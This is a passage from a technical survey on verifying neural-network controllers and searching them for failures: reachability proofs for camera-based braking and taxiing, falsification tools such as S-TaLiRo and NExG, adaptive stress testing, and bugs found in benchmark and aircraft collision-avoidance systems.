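| Katz and colleagues | 661 | not stated |
| Composition | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition, two periods joined | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The set from the older method was 175 per cent larger than the best one. The extra precision matters most where a proof is barely possible. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-period method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. The two-period method took about 77 times as much computing as composition alone.

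Their other example was an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state consists of only a distance and a speed, which they divided into 10,000 cells, and the images are 32 by 32 pixels. In the standard version, the controller updates 20 times a second. Simulations found 3,463 cells from which the car can crash, and analysing one control period at a time could not prove any of the other cells safe. As with the taxiing aircraft, the cause is the rounding to cells, which in the analysis lets a car that is almost standing still 60 metres away reach the obstacle in about five seconds.

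| Updates per second | Cells unsafe in simulation | Proved, one period | Proved, two joined | Proved, three joined | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The slower controller is slightly worse but much easier to verify. The proofs also cover something close to a single image for each distance, because Cai and colleagues let each of the generator's four latent variables range only from −0.01 to 0.01. They specify a standard normal distribution for these variables, and only about four in a billion draws from it have all four values in that range.

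ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that update frequency had the same effect on the taxiing aircraft. At ten updates per second, the set of cells that the aircraft might occupy spread out instead of settling near the centre line, while their method for continuous control still produced a small, stable set. However, they could not finish checking that the network stays within the error margins this method relies on. Even with a limit of 12 hours per cell, one verifier ran out of time on most cells. They suspect this is because the check compares the network's output with a linear function of its inputs, while the tools are designed for conditions on the output alone. In a few of the cells that the tools did resolve, the network exceeded the margin by about five per cent. Widening the margins by 10 per cent lowered the share of cells marked safe by only one percentage point, but the check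 again failed for most cells.

### Better models of the camera

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026), from the group behind CLIPPER, reports a safe-or-crash result for every cell of the greyscale braking system at 20 updates per second. The method first searches each cell for a crash by random simulation, then applies forward analysis, splitting, symbolic analysis of several steps at once and, finally, backward analysis from the crash states. With the generator of Cai and colleagues, it proved 6,536 cells safe, 3,774 of them by backward analysis, and found crashes in the other 3,464. Although the system has only two state variables, the work took 1,043 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, almost all of it on cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided.

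The generator imitates the camera poorly. Its images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to frames from the driving simulator, on a standard scale where identical images score 1. The most complete proof for a vision-based controller therefore applies to images that, according to Akinwande and colleagues, match the scene's average brightness but lose its structure.

Another proposed stand-in for the camera is a small network called a stochastic world model. Its inputs are the state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of real conditions, which is not true of a GAN's latent variables. On the greyscale images, the new model scored 0.713 with 30,000 parameters, while the GAN had 430,000 parameters. On colour images, it scored 0.823, and a GAN with 3.86 million parameters scored 0.489.

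With this model, Akinwande and colleagues settled 82 per cent of the cells in the colour version of the braking system after 550 hours. Nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed, and the team expects the full job to take about 3,600 hours. The colour GAN had produced a problem too large for the processor's memory. The team also had to replace the part of the controller that reads the image, because the original uses attention layers, for which verifiers compute loose bounds. In ten hours they could prove 120 cells with the simpler replacement and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network, however, estimates the distance with less than half the replacement's error.

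Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent variables, so that each state has exactly one image. They argue that because a latent variable has no physical meaning, its range has to be wide, which makes the verifier consider many images that the camera would never show. They also train the stand-in for the camera so that the controller gives the same commands for its images as for real ones, and so that it reproduces most accurately the pixels that affect those commands. On four systems, the computed range for the safety margin was between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

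Geng and colleagues also changed how they split undecided cells. Some cells contain both safe and unsafe starting states, so they use simulations to estimate the boundary between the two and cut there. In other cells the computed set is too loose, and they cut the state variable that most affects the controller's commands. On a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, this left 8.18 per cent of the initial set undecided within the time limit, compared with 21.88 per cent when they halved every variable.

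Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes camera-based controllers hard to verify. They are right if the goal is a guarantee that covers changing light and weather. A deterministic model like this can still help determine whether the controller would be safe under fixed conditions, and a controller that fails that test needs no further analysis.

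All these stand-ins are learned, and none comes with a proven limit on how far its images can differ from the camera's. Estornell and colleagues avoid learning for simple scenes. They cut the picture into objects and describe the movement of each one as a known function of the state. For a single object, such as a robot arm in front of a background, each pixel is

$$\alpha \cdot \text{arm} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{background}$$

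where $\alpha$ states how much of the pixel the arm covers. If the arm is 40 pixels long and its angle is uncertain by five degrees, its tip may lie anywhere along about 3.5 pixels. There $\alpha$ has a wide range, while pixels far from the arm are known exactly. The method computes linear bounds on each pixel in terms of the arm's angle, and ordinary tools carry these through the controller and the plant. The result encloses every image that the scene can produce, provided that the description of the scene is right. Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three simple simulated tasks with a cart, a pendulum and a two-link arm. A street scene would be much harder to divide into a few objects with known movements.

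### Bounding the error instead of the image

Another approach leaves the images out of the proof and assumes that perception returns the true state plus an error within fixed bounds. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) takes this approach and computes, on a grid of states, how close to failure the worst possible errors can bring the plant within a given time.

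They applied this to the taxiing aircraft with a much gentler steering rule than Katz and colleagues used. They took the error bounds from a test set of simulator images and widened them step by step. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead is safe for 20 seconds as long as the errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68 per cent of those observed. With bounds that cover 99.7 per cent, it is no longer safe. At ten images per second, a 20-second run has 200 images, so if errors were independent, about half of all runs would contain at least one error outside the 99.68 per cent bounds. Such an error might not push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

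The approach separates how wrong perception can be from how much error the controller can tolerate, and it calculates the tolerable error quickly, taking two seconds or less per calculation for the aircraft. Lin and colleagues also analysed a lunar rover that drives at night and loses track of its position while its headlights are off. Its controller is a neural network, so they first used a verifier to bound the steering commands, which took about half an hour. They then used the bounds to work out how long the rover can safely drive in the dark before it must switch the lights on. In a simpler test with one obstacle, the newer version of NNV computed sets of unsafe starting states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs.

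The main limit is the size of the grid. The rover has three state variables, so with time as a fourth dimension and 100 points per dimension, the verifier had to bound the network at 100 million points. The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables and would need $10^{24}$ points at the same resolution, even before counting time.

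## How can a tool find a bug when it cannot complete a proof?

A single unsafe run disproves a safety claim, so a tool can find a violation by simulating runs even when the sets it computes are far too loose for a proof. This search is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as effective at finding bugs but without guarantees. The methods below differ in how they choose the next run and in how much information they need about the plant and the network.

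### Random runs and corners

Before it attempts a proof, CORA simulates random runs and encloses any violating run in a tight reachable set, a check called validated simulation. JuliaReach uses the same check but starts from a point that its developers choose.

A safety proof requires that no part of the computed set touch the unsafe states. To confirm a violation, the tool must show that the whole set is unsafe at some moment, because the true run could be anywhere inside it. Suppose an angle must stay below 1. If the computed range at some moment is 1.04 to 1.05, the violation is certain. If it is 0.999 to 1.001, the tool needs a more precise calculation or a clearer violation.

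An engine too imprecise for a proof can often do this because it starts from a point instead of a large set. In the earlier toy loop, where the analysis lost the link between state and command, the computed range grew by a factor of 1.5 per step. If the half-width starts at $10^{-15}$, about the size of a rounding error, and another $10^{-15}$ is added at every step, it is only about two millionths after 50 steps.

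JuliaReach disproved two of the false claims in the competition, those for the airplane and the more robust double-pendulum controller, with validated simulations that took 2 and 0.4 seconds. It started both simulations from the highest initial value of every variable. The airplane violated its specification within seven control periods and the pendulum within 18.

The simulator found these bugs, and the proof engine only confirmed them. CROWN-Reach also refuted both claims by simulation, and Sasaki and colleagues mention no enclosure around its simulated runs. An enclosure matters most when a run barely crosses the limit.

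Where a tool looks can matter more than how often. The airplane has six variables that vary at the start (three velocities and three angles), each between 0 and 1. Suppose that the controller failed only when all six were in the top tenth of their ranges. The failures would then fill

$$0.1^6 = 0.000001$$

of the initial set, or one millionth. The probability that 10,000 random runs include at least one failure is

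$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

and reaching 95 per cent would take about three million runs. The initial set has only $2^6 = 64$ corners, though, and one of them has all six variables at 1. Testing the corners therefore finds the failure in at most 64 runs.

A violation is probably much easier to find in the real benchmark, since CORA found one with random runs. The top corner of the initial set is still a bad starting point. The specification allows the airplane to drift sideways by at most 1, and the equations of motion give a sideways ground speed of 1.27 at that corner, compared with 0.54 at the centre of the set.

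Corner tests would miss failures in the middle tenth of every range, even though these would fill the same millionth of the set. The number of corners also doubles with each variable, from 64 for six variables to 4,096 for 12 and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for 72. For a given number of runs, the success of random sampling depends only on the share of the set that fails. If one per cent of starting states fail, 300 random runs have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure, whether the plant has two variables or 72. It therefore makes sense to try both methods.

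### Measuring how close a run comes to failing

Random sampling treats a run that almost violated the specification like one that was never in danger. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, can tell them apart. It gives each run a number called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, give the rules for calculating it:

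| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| a quantity is above zero | the value of the quantity |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| A at every time in an interval | the smallest value over the interval |
| A at some time in an interval | the largest value over the interval |

For cruise control, the rules give

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 5} \bigl( D(t) - 10 - 1.4\,v_{ego}(t) \bigr)$$

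The earlier run, in which the ego car ignores the lead car and holds its speed, has a robustness of about 15 metres. For a goal specification, the calculation takes the smallest margin at each moment, then the largest of these values over the run. Suppose a vehicle must reach a region within 0.6 of the origin in one direction and 0.2 in the other. If it is at 0.1 and 0.15 at its best moment, the margins are 0.5 and 0.05, so the robustness is 0.05.

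Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. The tool chooses a starting state, simulates the run, calculates its robustness and uses the result to choose the next starting state. It stops when the robustness falls below zero. If disturbances also vary, the tool describes them with a few numbers and searches over those too. For example, it could represent five seconds of braking by the lead car as one constant value per second, which adds five numbers to the search.

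S-TaLiRo and Breach are two well-known tools of this kind. S-TaLiRo includes a search that takes random steps and always accepts a step that lowers the robustness. It also accepts some steps that raise the robustness, because otherwise it could get stuck at a point where every small change raises it. Under the usual rule, the search accepts an increase of $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. With S-TaLiRo's default of $\beta = 50$, that probability is 61 per cent for an increase of 0.01 and less than one per cent for an increase of 0.1.

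These tools need only a simulator and a formal specification. If the simulator can also calculate gradients, which show how the robustness changes with each input, the search can follow them toward lower robustness. But scoring combined requirements by their smallest margin can mislead any such search. Suppose an aircraft must keep its altitude error below 100 feet and its pitch angle below 0.1 radians. The angle's margin can never exceed 0.1, so it is usually the smaller number, and the search may ignore an altitude error that is growing to 95 feet. Kötz and colleagues call this the scale problem and name a tool, ForeSee, that addresses it by manipulating the structure of the formula.

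The number of runs matters when each one is a slow simulation or a physical experiment. FalConN, a tool by Kötz and colleagues, does more computation between runs so that it needs fewer of them. After an initial run with random inputs, it trains a neural network to predict the plant's rates of change, and the user can build in any known equations. It then approximates the network with an explicit formula and calculates the input signal that gives the lowest robustness under that formula.

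Finally, FalConN tries this input on the real system. If the system violates the specification, the search ends. Otherwise, FalConN adds the new run to its data and trains again. An inaccurate model can waste an experiment but can't produce a false alarm. On benchmarks from the 2024 ARCH competition, Kötz and colleagues report that FalConN needed orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimisation methods that do not model the dynamics.

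### Steering runs with a learned sensitivity model

Robustness shows how far a run is from a violation but not how to change the starting state to get closer. A sensitivity model estimates this change. In Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, the central quantity is inverse sensitivity, the change in the starting state that would shift the state at time $t$ by a vector $v$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(x_t, v, t) = \xi^{-1}(x_t + v,\, t) - \xi^{-1}(x_t,\, t)$$

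Here $\xi^{-1}(y, t)$ is the starting state from which the loop reaches $y$ after time $t$. If a loop halves its state at every step, a run that starts at 0.4 reaches 0.05 after three steps. To reach 0.1 instead, it has to start 0.4 higher, at 0.8, because three halvings reduce every difference to an eighth.

Most loops have no such simple formula, so Goyal and Duggirala train a neural network to estimate it. Any two simulated runs provide training examples. The difference between their states at time $t$ is $v$, and the difference between their starting states is the correct output. The method therefore needs neither the equations of motion nor a way to simulate backwards in time.

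To reach a target state, the tool simulates a run, measures how far it ends from the target, uses the model to compute the corresponding change in the starting state, and repeats from the new start. Goyal and Duggirala tried this on a car that must climb a hill and a quadrotor with six state variables, both with neural controllers. After five rounds on the quadrotor, the remaining distance was 2 to 13 per cent of the original, depending on the target.

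The model's error did not vanish close to the target, so the search often stalled there. The successor, by Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, in *NExG*, learns only the direction in which to move the starting state and takes small steps. Each step aims to cover a fraction $s$ of the distance measured at the last simulation, and the tool takes $p$ steps between simulations. With a perfect model, the distance after $k$ simulations would be

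$$d_k = (1 - sp)^k\, d_0$$

On a benchmark with three state variables, the initial distance was 0.39 and the tolerance 0.004. The formula predicts 456 simulations for $s = 0.01$ and $p = 1$, 44 for $s = 0.1$ and $p = 1$, and 7 for $s = 0.1$ and $p = 5$. The measured counts were 418, 41 and 7.

To falsify a safety claim, NExG simulates one run, picks a random unsafe state, and finds the moment when the run comes closest to it. It then changes the starting state step by step to bring the run closer to the unsafe state at that moment, moving the starting state back into the initial set if a step takes it outside. It stops when the robustness becomes negative, meaning the run violates the safety claim, even if the run hasn't reached the chosen state.

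Goyal and colleagues compared NExG with S-TaLiRo on 20 systems with neural controllers, repeating each search 250 times. NExG's average robustness was negative for 17 systems, while S-TaLiRo's was negative for nine. On four cruise-control systems, NExG needed between 9 and 34 runs on average, while S-TaLiRo used nearly all of its limit of 150.

These counts leave out NExG's training data, which took 440 runs per system (40 random runs and ten close neighbours of each), so for a single specification S-TaLiRo used fewer runs overall. NExG has the advantage when an engineer tests many specifications on the same loop, because it can reuse the model. The unsafe sets were small boxes, many only 0.05 wide in each variable, so the comparison mainly tests how well each tool hits a small target. Goyal and colleagues did not compare computing times because the tools run on different platforms.

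There is a proof that the steering converges, but only under strict conditions. For example, if some differences between starting states shrink to a tenth over the chosen time and others grow tenfold, the model's relative error must be below one per cent everywhere. The trained models had average relative errors of 4 to 17 per cent. The proof also assumes that the starting state can move anywhere, whereas a counterexample has to start inside the initial set. The evidence that the steering works well is therefore mostly empirical.

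The two kinds of search can also work together. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no violation in 100 runs. NExG then started from the best of those runs and found a counterexample on its fourth run.

### Training an adversary

Disturbances such as wind gusts or sensor noise add new unknowns at every control period. With two disturbances per period, a run of 50 periods has 100 unknowns, and the box of their possible values has $2^{100}$ corners. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, keeps the controller fixed and trains a second program, the adversary, to choose the disturbances at each period before the simulator advances the plant. Reinforcement learning or a tree search improves the adversary's choices over many runs.

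In a typical version, the adversary's total reward for a run is

$$R = \sum_t \log p(e_t) \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run fails} \\ M + d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p(e_t)$ is the probability, or probability density, of the disturbance at time $t$, $M$ is a large penalty, and $d$ is the smallest distance between the run and the unsafe states. The second term pushes the adversary towards failures, and the first makes it prefer likely ones.

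Suppose the disturbances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the plant fails if they add up to 6 within ten periods. Apart from a constant, a disturbance $e$ contributes $-e^2/2$ to the reward. A single disturbance of 6 lowers the reward by 18, while ten disturbances of 0.6 lower it by 1.8 in total. The ten small disturbances are about 11 million times as likely as the single large one, so they earn the higher reward. Finding them is also more useful to an engineer, who can do little about a single gust that almost never occurs.

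The method needs a realistic probability model and a simulator that lets the tester set the disturbances. If the model underestimates strong gusts, the failures that the adversary ranks as most likely may not be the most likely in practice. Training can take many simulation runs, and the adversary is not guaranteed to find the most likely failure, or any failure.

### Exact search over a few steps

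In VerticalCAS, the pilot is the disturbance and can choose among three accelerations at each step. A tester could simulate every sequence of choices from one starting state, but the aircraft's starting altitude relative to the intruder can take infinitely many values. To cover them all, Akintunde and colleagues use the mixed-integer programs described earlier, one for each sequence. The solver searches each program for a starting state from which the aircraft is too close to the intruder after a given number of steps, and any solution contains the complete counterexample.

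For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, the search found a violation at the third step. The networks advise a climb at every step, and the pilot chooses the weakest permitted acceleration, a quarter of gravity. The equations of motion then give the following run:

| Time | Climb rate of the aircraft | Altitude of the intruder relative to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −22.5 ft/s | −129.0 ft |
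| 1 s | −14.5 ft/s | −110.5 ft |
| 2 s | −6.4 ft/s | −100.1 ft |
| 3 s | 1.7 ft/s | −97.7 ft |

The unsafe zone begins at 100 feet, so the aircraft is a tenth of a foot outside it after two seconds and inside it after three. With the same advisories but the middle acceleration, the gap would never fall below 102.8 feet.

Finding a violation was much faster than proving that none exists. In a four-step search that solved the programs one after another, the tool took 1.4 seconds to find a violation for a descent at 25.5 feet per second and 110 seconds to prove that there was none at 19.5 feet per second. The proof had to show that none of the 81 programs had a solution, but in the violation cases the first program had one.

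Akintunde and colleagues designed the method for shallow bugs, which appear within a few steps of the start. They borrow the idea from bounded model checking of software and hardware, where experience shows that many bugs are shallow. Limiting the number of steps also avoids the unbounded problem, which is undecidable.

Unlike a simulation, an exact search requires the network's weights, ReLU neurons and piecewise-linear equations of motion. When the equations are not piecewise linear, a tool such as *OVERT* searches piecewise-linear enclosures of them, so it must simulate any solution it finds to confirm that the bug is real.

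### Candidates from branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into pieces and bounds each piece, can also produce counterexamples. Take the limiter network from earlier, $y = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$, and the false claim that $y$ stays below 0.9 for every $x$ between −1 and 2. After a split at zero, the left piece is safe because $y = 0$ there. On the right piece, a lower line with slope ½ for the second neuron gives

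$$y \;\le\; x - \tfrac12 (x - 1) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$$

This bound reaches 1.5 at $x = 2$, so it cannot prove the claim, but it suggests an input to test. Running the network at $x = 2$ gives $y = 1$, which is a real counterexample. If the result had been below 0.9, the tool would have split the right piece again.

The same reasoning shows why corners are good test points. A linear function on a box always reaches its lowest value at a corner. Over a small initial set, the final state of many loops depends almost linearly on the starting state, so the run with the lowest robustness often starts at or near a corner. The slopes of the linear bounds can be used to choose which corner to try first, which could replace 64 simulations with one.

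In the competition, however, no bugs are credited to branch-and-bound. CROWN-Reach uses branch-and-bound to refine reachable sets and has a separate falsifier based on sampling. Sasaki and colleagues attribute CROWN-Reach's refutations to simulation.

Bounds can also narrow a falsifier's search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses them this way for ordinary control software with branches. If the software can take one of $k$ paths in each control period, there are $k^H$ sequences of paths over $H$ periods. RampoNN groups these sequences into a tree and computes bounds on the robustness of each group. A group whose lower bound is positive is safe, so RampoNN drops it along with everything that branches from it. It ranks the remaining groups by how likely they seem to violate the specification and passes them to a falsifier.

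Tsujio and colleagues tested RampoNN on a water tank and a car engine and report that it cut search time by up to 98 per cent. In their setting, the network models the plant and the controller is conventional code, so the pruning is only as reliable as the assumed limit on the plant model's error. The same combination of bounds and search could work for a neural controller, with the bounds excluding parts of the initial set, but neither case study used one.

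### What the methods need and how their cost grows

| Method | What it needs | Effect of a larger controller network |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs and corners | a simulator | each run takes proportionally longer |
| Validated simulation | the plant's equations and the network's weights | more calculation per step, but usually no splitting |
| Minimising robustness | a simulator and a formal specification, with gradients optional | each run takes proportionally longer |
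| Learned sensitivity | a simulator that can start from any chosen state, plus training runs | each run takes proportionally longer |
| Trained adversary | a simulator with adjustable disturbances and their probabilities | each run takes proportionally longer |
| Exact search | piecewise-linear equations and ReLU weights | solving time can double with each undecided neuron |
| Branch-and-bound | equations, or enclosures of them, and the network's weights | the number of pieces can grow exponentially |

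The quadrotor's controller has about 9,300 weights, so the network does about 465,000 multiplications in a run of 50 control periods. A fully connected controller with ten million weights would need 500 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second. If the simulator has to render camera images, rendering them will often take longer than running the network.

For simulation methods, the number of runs usually matters more than the size of the network. The number needed depends on how rare the failures are and how well the search is guided. A larger network can still make the search harder if its commands change abruptly between neighbouring states, because the result of one run then gives little information about the next.

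## Which bugs have been found in practice, and in how large networks?

Most published closed-loop counterexamples are for controllers with a few hundred neurons, the same kind of network researchers try out proofs on. Simulation has also found failures in networks with millions or billions of weights, which are far too large for any closed-loop proof.

### The competition's false claims

Seven of the 23 claims in the 2026 competition are false: one about the airplane, one about a double pendulum and five about VerticalCAS. Refuting a claim took less computing than proving one, based on totals of the times that Sasaki and colleagues report. These totals leave out proofs for reduced initial sets.

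| Tool | Claims refuted | Total time | Claims proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 7 | 13 s | 13 | 484 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 7 | 8 s | 14 | 3,724 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 2 s | 11 | 917 s |

The totals are for different claims, so some of the gap may come from differences between the systems. The double pendulum allows a closer comparison, because the competition has two controllers for the same plant and checks each over 20 control periods. CROWN-Reach refuted the claim for one controller in 1.2 seconds and proved the claim for the other in 67 seconds. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds for the refutation and 14 minutes for the proof.

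The refuted controller is the one labelled "more robust", but the two specifications differ. The more robust controller must keep all four variables between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, while the less robust one may let them range from −1.7 to 2 for one second. In the failing run, both angles start at 1.3 and grow at a rate of 1.3 per second. Without braking they would pass 1.5 after 0.15 seconds, and stopping them in time takes a deceleration of at least

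$$\frac{1.3^2}{2 \times 0.2} \approx 4.2$$

The controller might well meet the looser specification, but the competition does not test it on that.

The airplane's network has 220 neurons, and the three tools refuted the claim about it in 2 to 7 seconds. The quadrotor has the same number of state variables, 12, and a network of similar size, but the fastest proof for it took 33 seconds. From the top corner of the initial set, the airplane starts with a sideways speed of 1.27 and drifts more than 1 unit to the side within 0.7 seconds. Its average sideways speed must have been above 1.4, so the controller let the drift speed up when it should have slowed the drift down.

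The five VerticalCAS cases are the quickest to refute, at a fifth of a second or less, but four of them say little about the networks. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and must stay at least 100 feet away vertically. No advisory allows the pilot to accelerate upwards by more than a third of gravity, or 10.73 feet per second squared. An aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second still sinks by

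$$2 \times 25.5 - \tfrac12 \times 10.73 \times 2^2 \approx 29.5 \text{ feet}$$

in the first two seconds, which takes it from 129 feet to 99.5. At 28.5 feet per second, it breaks the limit from every starting altitude. A descent advisory would only bring it closer sooner. The claims for these two speeds are thus false whatever the networks advise, and both pilot models fail for that reason.

The fifth case, the descent at 22.5 feet per second traced earlier with the least helpful pilot, does depend on the networks. If they had issued a strengthened climb advisory instead of the ordinary one, the pilot would have had to accelerate at the full third of gravity, and the gap would never have fallen below 105 feet. The training may explain the weaker choice, because the reward that shaped the networks penalises a jump from "clear of conflict" to a strengthened advisory (Julian and Kochenderfer,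 2019, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*).

None of the five violations is a near mid-air collision, which requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time. The competition checks only altitude, and the violations occur in the first few seconds of encounters that begin 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

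The competition reused its 2025 benchmarks, so its refutations are also not new discoveries. They are good evidence that tools can confirm a failure quickly, but weaker evidence that the tools would find an unfamiliar one.

### Collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each. In 2017 the solver Reluplex proved that they obey many input-output rules and found inputs that violate others. In 2022 Bak and Tran found near collisions, which are stronger evidence of danger than a single wrong advisory because each is a complete run of the control loop. But these near collisions involve an early prototype and an idealised model of flight, so they do not show that any system in service is unsafe.

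Julian and Kochenderfer checked whether VerticalCAS keeps aircraft at least 100 feet apart vertically at the moment when their horizontal separation ends. They divided the possible states into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to determine which of the nine advisories the networks can give in each cell, which took 32.8 million queries and 175 processor-hours. They then tracked the reachable cells through a 40-second countdown.

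The analysis proved that no near collision can occur, from any altitude and climb rate in the model, if the pilot reacts at once and accelerates within the assumed limits. The guarantee failed when the pilot could accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity. It also failed when the pilot could lag by up to three seconds, and so might be following any advisory from that period.

The delay can cause the system to keep reversing its advice until the two aircraft meet. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot keeps climbing for three seconds and ends up above the intruder. The system then advises a climb just as the pilot starts to descend, and the cycle can repeat.

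Julian and Kochenderfer fixed this without retraining the networks. They added a penalty that stops the system from reversing its advice more than once, and when they repeated the analysis, they again found no possible near collision. The evidence for the failure is weaker than the evidence for the repair, because it consists of an overlap between over-approximated sets and the unsafe zone, and they describe the repeating cycle in words without reporting a simulated run.

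### Controllers that score well on average

Researchers usually judge a reinforcement learning controller by its mean return, the total reward per run averaged over many runs. A rare failure hardly affects this average. In a standard pendulum task, a pendulum that hangs straight down loses about 9.9 points per step, or nearly 2,000 points in a run of 200 steps. If one starting state in 200 leads to such a run and runs from all the others lose 150 points, the average loss is only 159 points.

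*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) reports that controllers with high mean returns still had many runs that keep collecting very low rewards. The controllers were deep networks trained by reinforcement learning, and smaller networks and short formulas derived from them. Their tasks were the pendulum and a cart that must swing a pole upright. The search for bad runs included simulations with a different integration method or time step from the one used in training.

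Some of the bad runs never end, because the pendulum returns to an earlier state and repeats the same motion. To prove that such an orbit exists and is not a rounding artefact, Cyranka and colleagues collect the conditions "each state follows from the one before, and the first from the last" in a function $G$ that is zero exactly on a true orbit. A numerical search supplies an approximate orbit. Interval arithmetic then bounds three quantities: $Y$, the size of the correction that one step of a Newton-like method would make; $Z_0$, the error in the approximate inverse used for that step; and $Z_2$, the amount by which the derivative changes within a distance $r^*$ of the approximate orbit, measured through the same inverse. If

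$$Z_0 + Z_2 < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{Y}{1 - Z_0 - Z_2} \le r^*$$

then exactly one true orbit lies within $r^*$ of the approximate one. With $Y = 10^{-9}$, $Z_0 = 0.1$ and $Z_2 = 0.3$, for example, the true orbit is less than two billionths away.

Proving one bad run of 1,000 steps required at least 163 bits of precision, while ordinary computer arithmetic uses 53. The extra precision was needed because the wrapping effect occurs even from a single starting point.

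The deep networks had fewer persistent failures than the formulas, although Cyranka and colleagues proved that a periodic orbit exists for one of the networks. This matters because engineers often prefer a short formula as a controller, believing it easier to inspect and verify. But these results come from only two simple tasks, so they may not hold in general.

Other groups have used verifiers to pick the best controller from a pool. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that independently trained networks tend to agree where they are right and disagree where they are wrong. One of its test cases is Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Aurora's developers trained it only on synthetic data, so its behaviour on real connections is uncertain.

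For each pair of networks, a verifier computes the largest disagreement $\alpha_{ij}$ over a whole range of inputs. It does this by repeatedly halving an interval: if some input makes the outputs differ by at least the midpoint, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. A network's score is its average disagreement with the $k-1$ others:

$$DS(N_i) = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_{ij}$$

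Suppose the outputs of three networks differ by at most 0.1 between the first and second, 0.9 between the first and third, and 0.8 between the second and third. Averaging each network's differences from the other two gives scores of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.85, so the third network looks worst. Amir and colleagues discard the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recompute the scores for the rest and repeat. A pool of 16 networks has 120 pairs, and ten binary-search steps per pair require 1,200 queries, which is feasible only because the networks are small.

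Amir and colleagues report that this ranking identified the networks that perform well on unfamiliar inputs, and that it worked better than using gradients to search for disagreements. A gradient search can stop at a small disagreement and miss a larger one elsewhere, while a verifier covers the whole range, up to the chosen accuracy. Neither method can expose an error that all the networks share, and a disagreement does not show which of two networks is wrong.

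In 2021 Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues applied whiRL, their verification platform for learned controllers in computer systems, to a video-streaming controller, a job scheduler and Aurora. It proved that the controllers meet some basic requirements and found specific scenarios in which they violate others. Amir, Corsi and colleagues studied controllers for a small robot that navigates without a map. They used a verifier to rule out controllers that could collide with an obstacle or circle forever, then tested the remaining ones on a physical robot.

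The clearest case of a bug that led to a better controller comes from an experimental Boeing taxiing system, in which a network uses a camera to follow the runway's centre line. In 2020 Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested it with the toolkit VerifAI and a flight simulator. They varied conditions such as the time of day and the weather, and found runs in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line or even left the runway. They traced the failures to distinct causes, confirmed these with further tests and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures. The method required no proof, only the simulator and a way to describe the conditions. The racing-car study also suggests that testing can find failures that proofs miss, because reflections that its proofs left out caused most of the crashes.

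### Networks far larger than any proof covers

The largest controller in a competition proof has 500 neurons. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, uses networks with tens of millions of weights. In 2023 Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that an adversary they had trained against a fixed copy of KataGo won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo played at superhuman strength.

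Human amateurs can beat the adversary. It defeats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the group, which KataGo does not recognise as in danger until too late. Human players have learned to beat KataGo the same way. Later training against such attacks helped Go programs resist the known ones, but newly trained adversaries found others.

Go has the same structure as a closed loop with disturbances, though it has no equations of motion. The network acts, the opponent responds, and each action affects what the network sees next. Averaging over ordinary games would not have shown the weakness, because normal opponents hardly ever play into such positions. Unlike a tester of a physical machine, the adversary also had an exact model, the rules of Go, so every simulated win was a real win.

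The largest robot-control networks under test are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Wang, Zhou and colleagues built VLATest, a testing framework that generates random simulated scenes, varying the objects on the table, the lighting and the camera angle. They tested seven models with it and concluded that the models are not robust enough for practical use. The largest, OpenVLA, has about seven billion weights, some 750,000 times as many as the competition's quadrotor controller.

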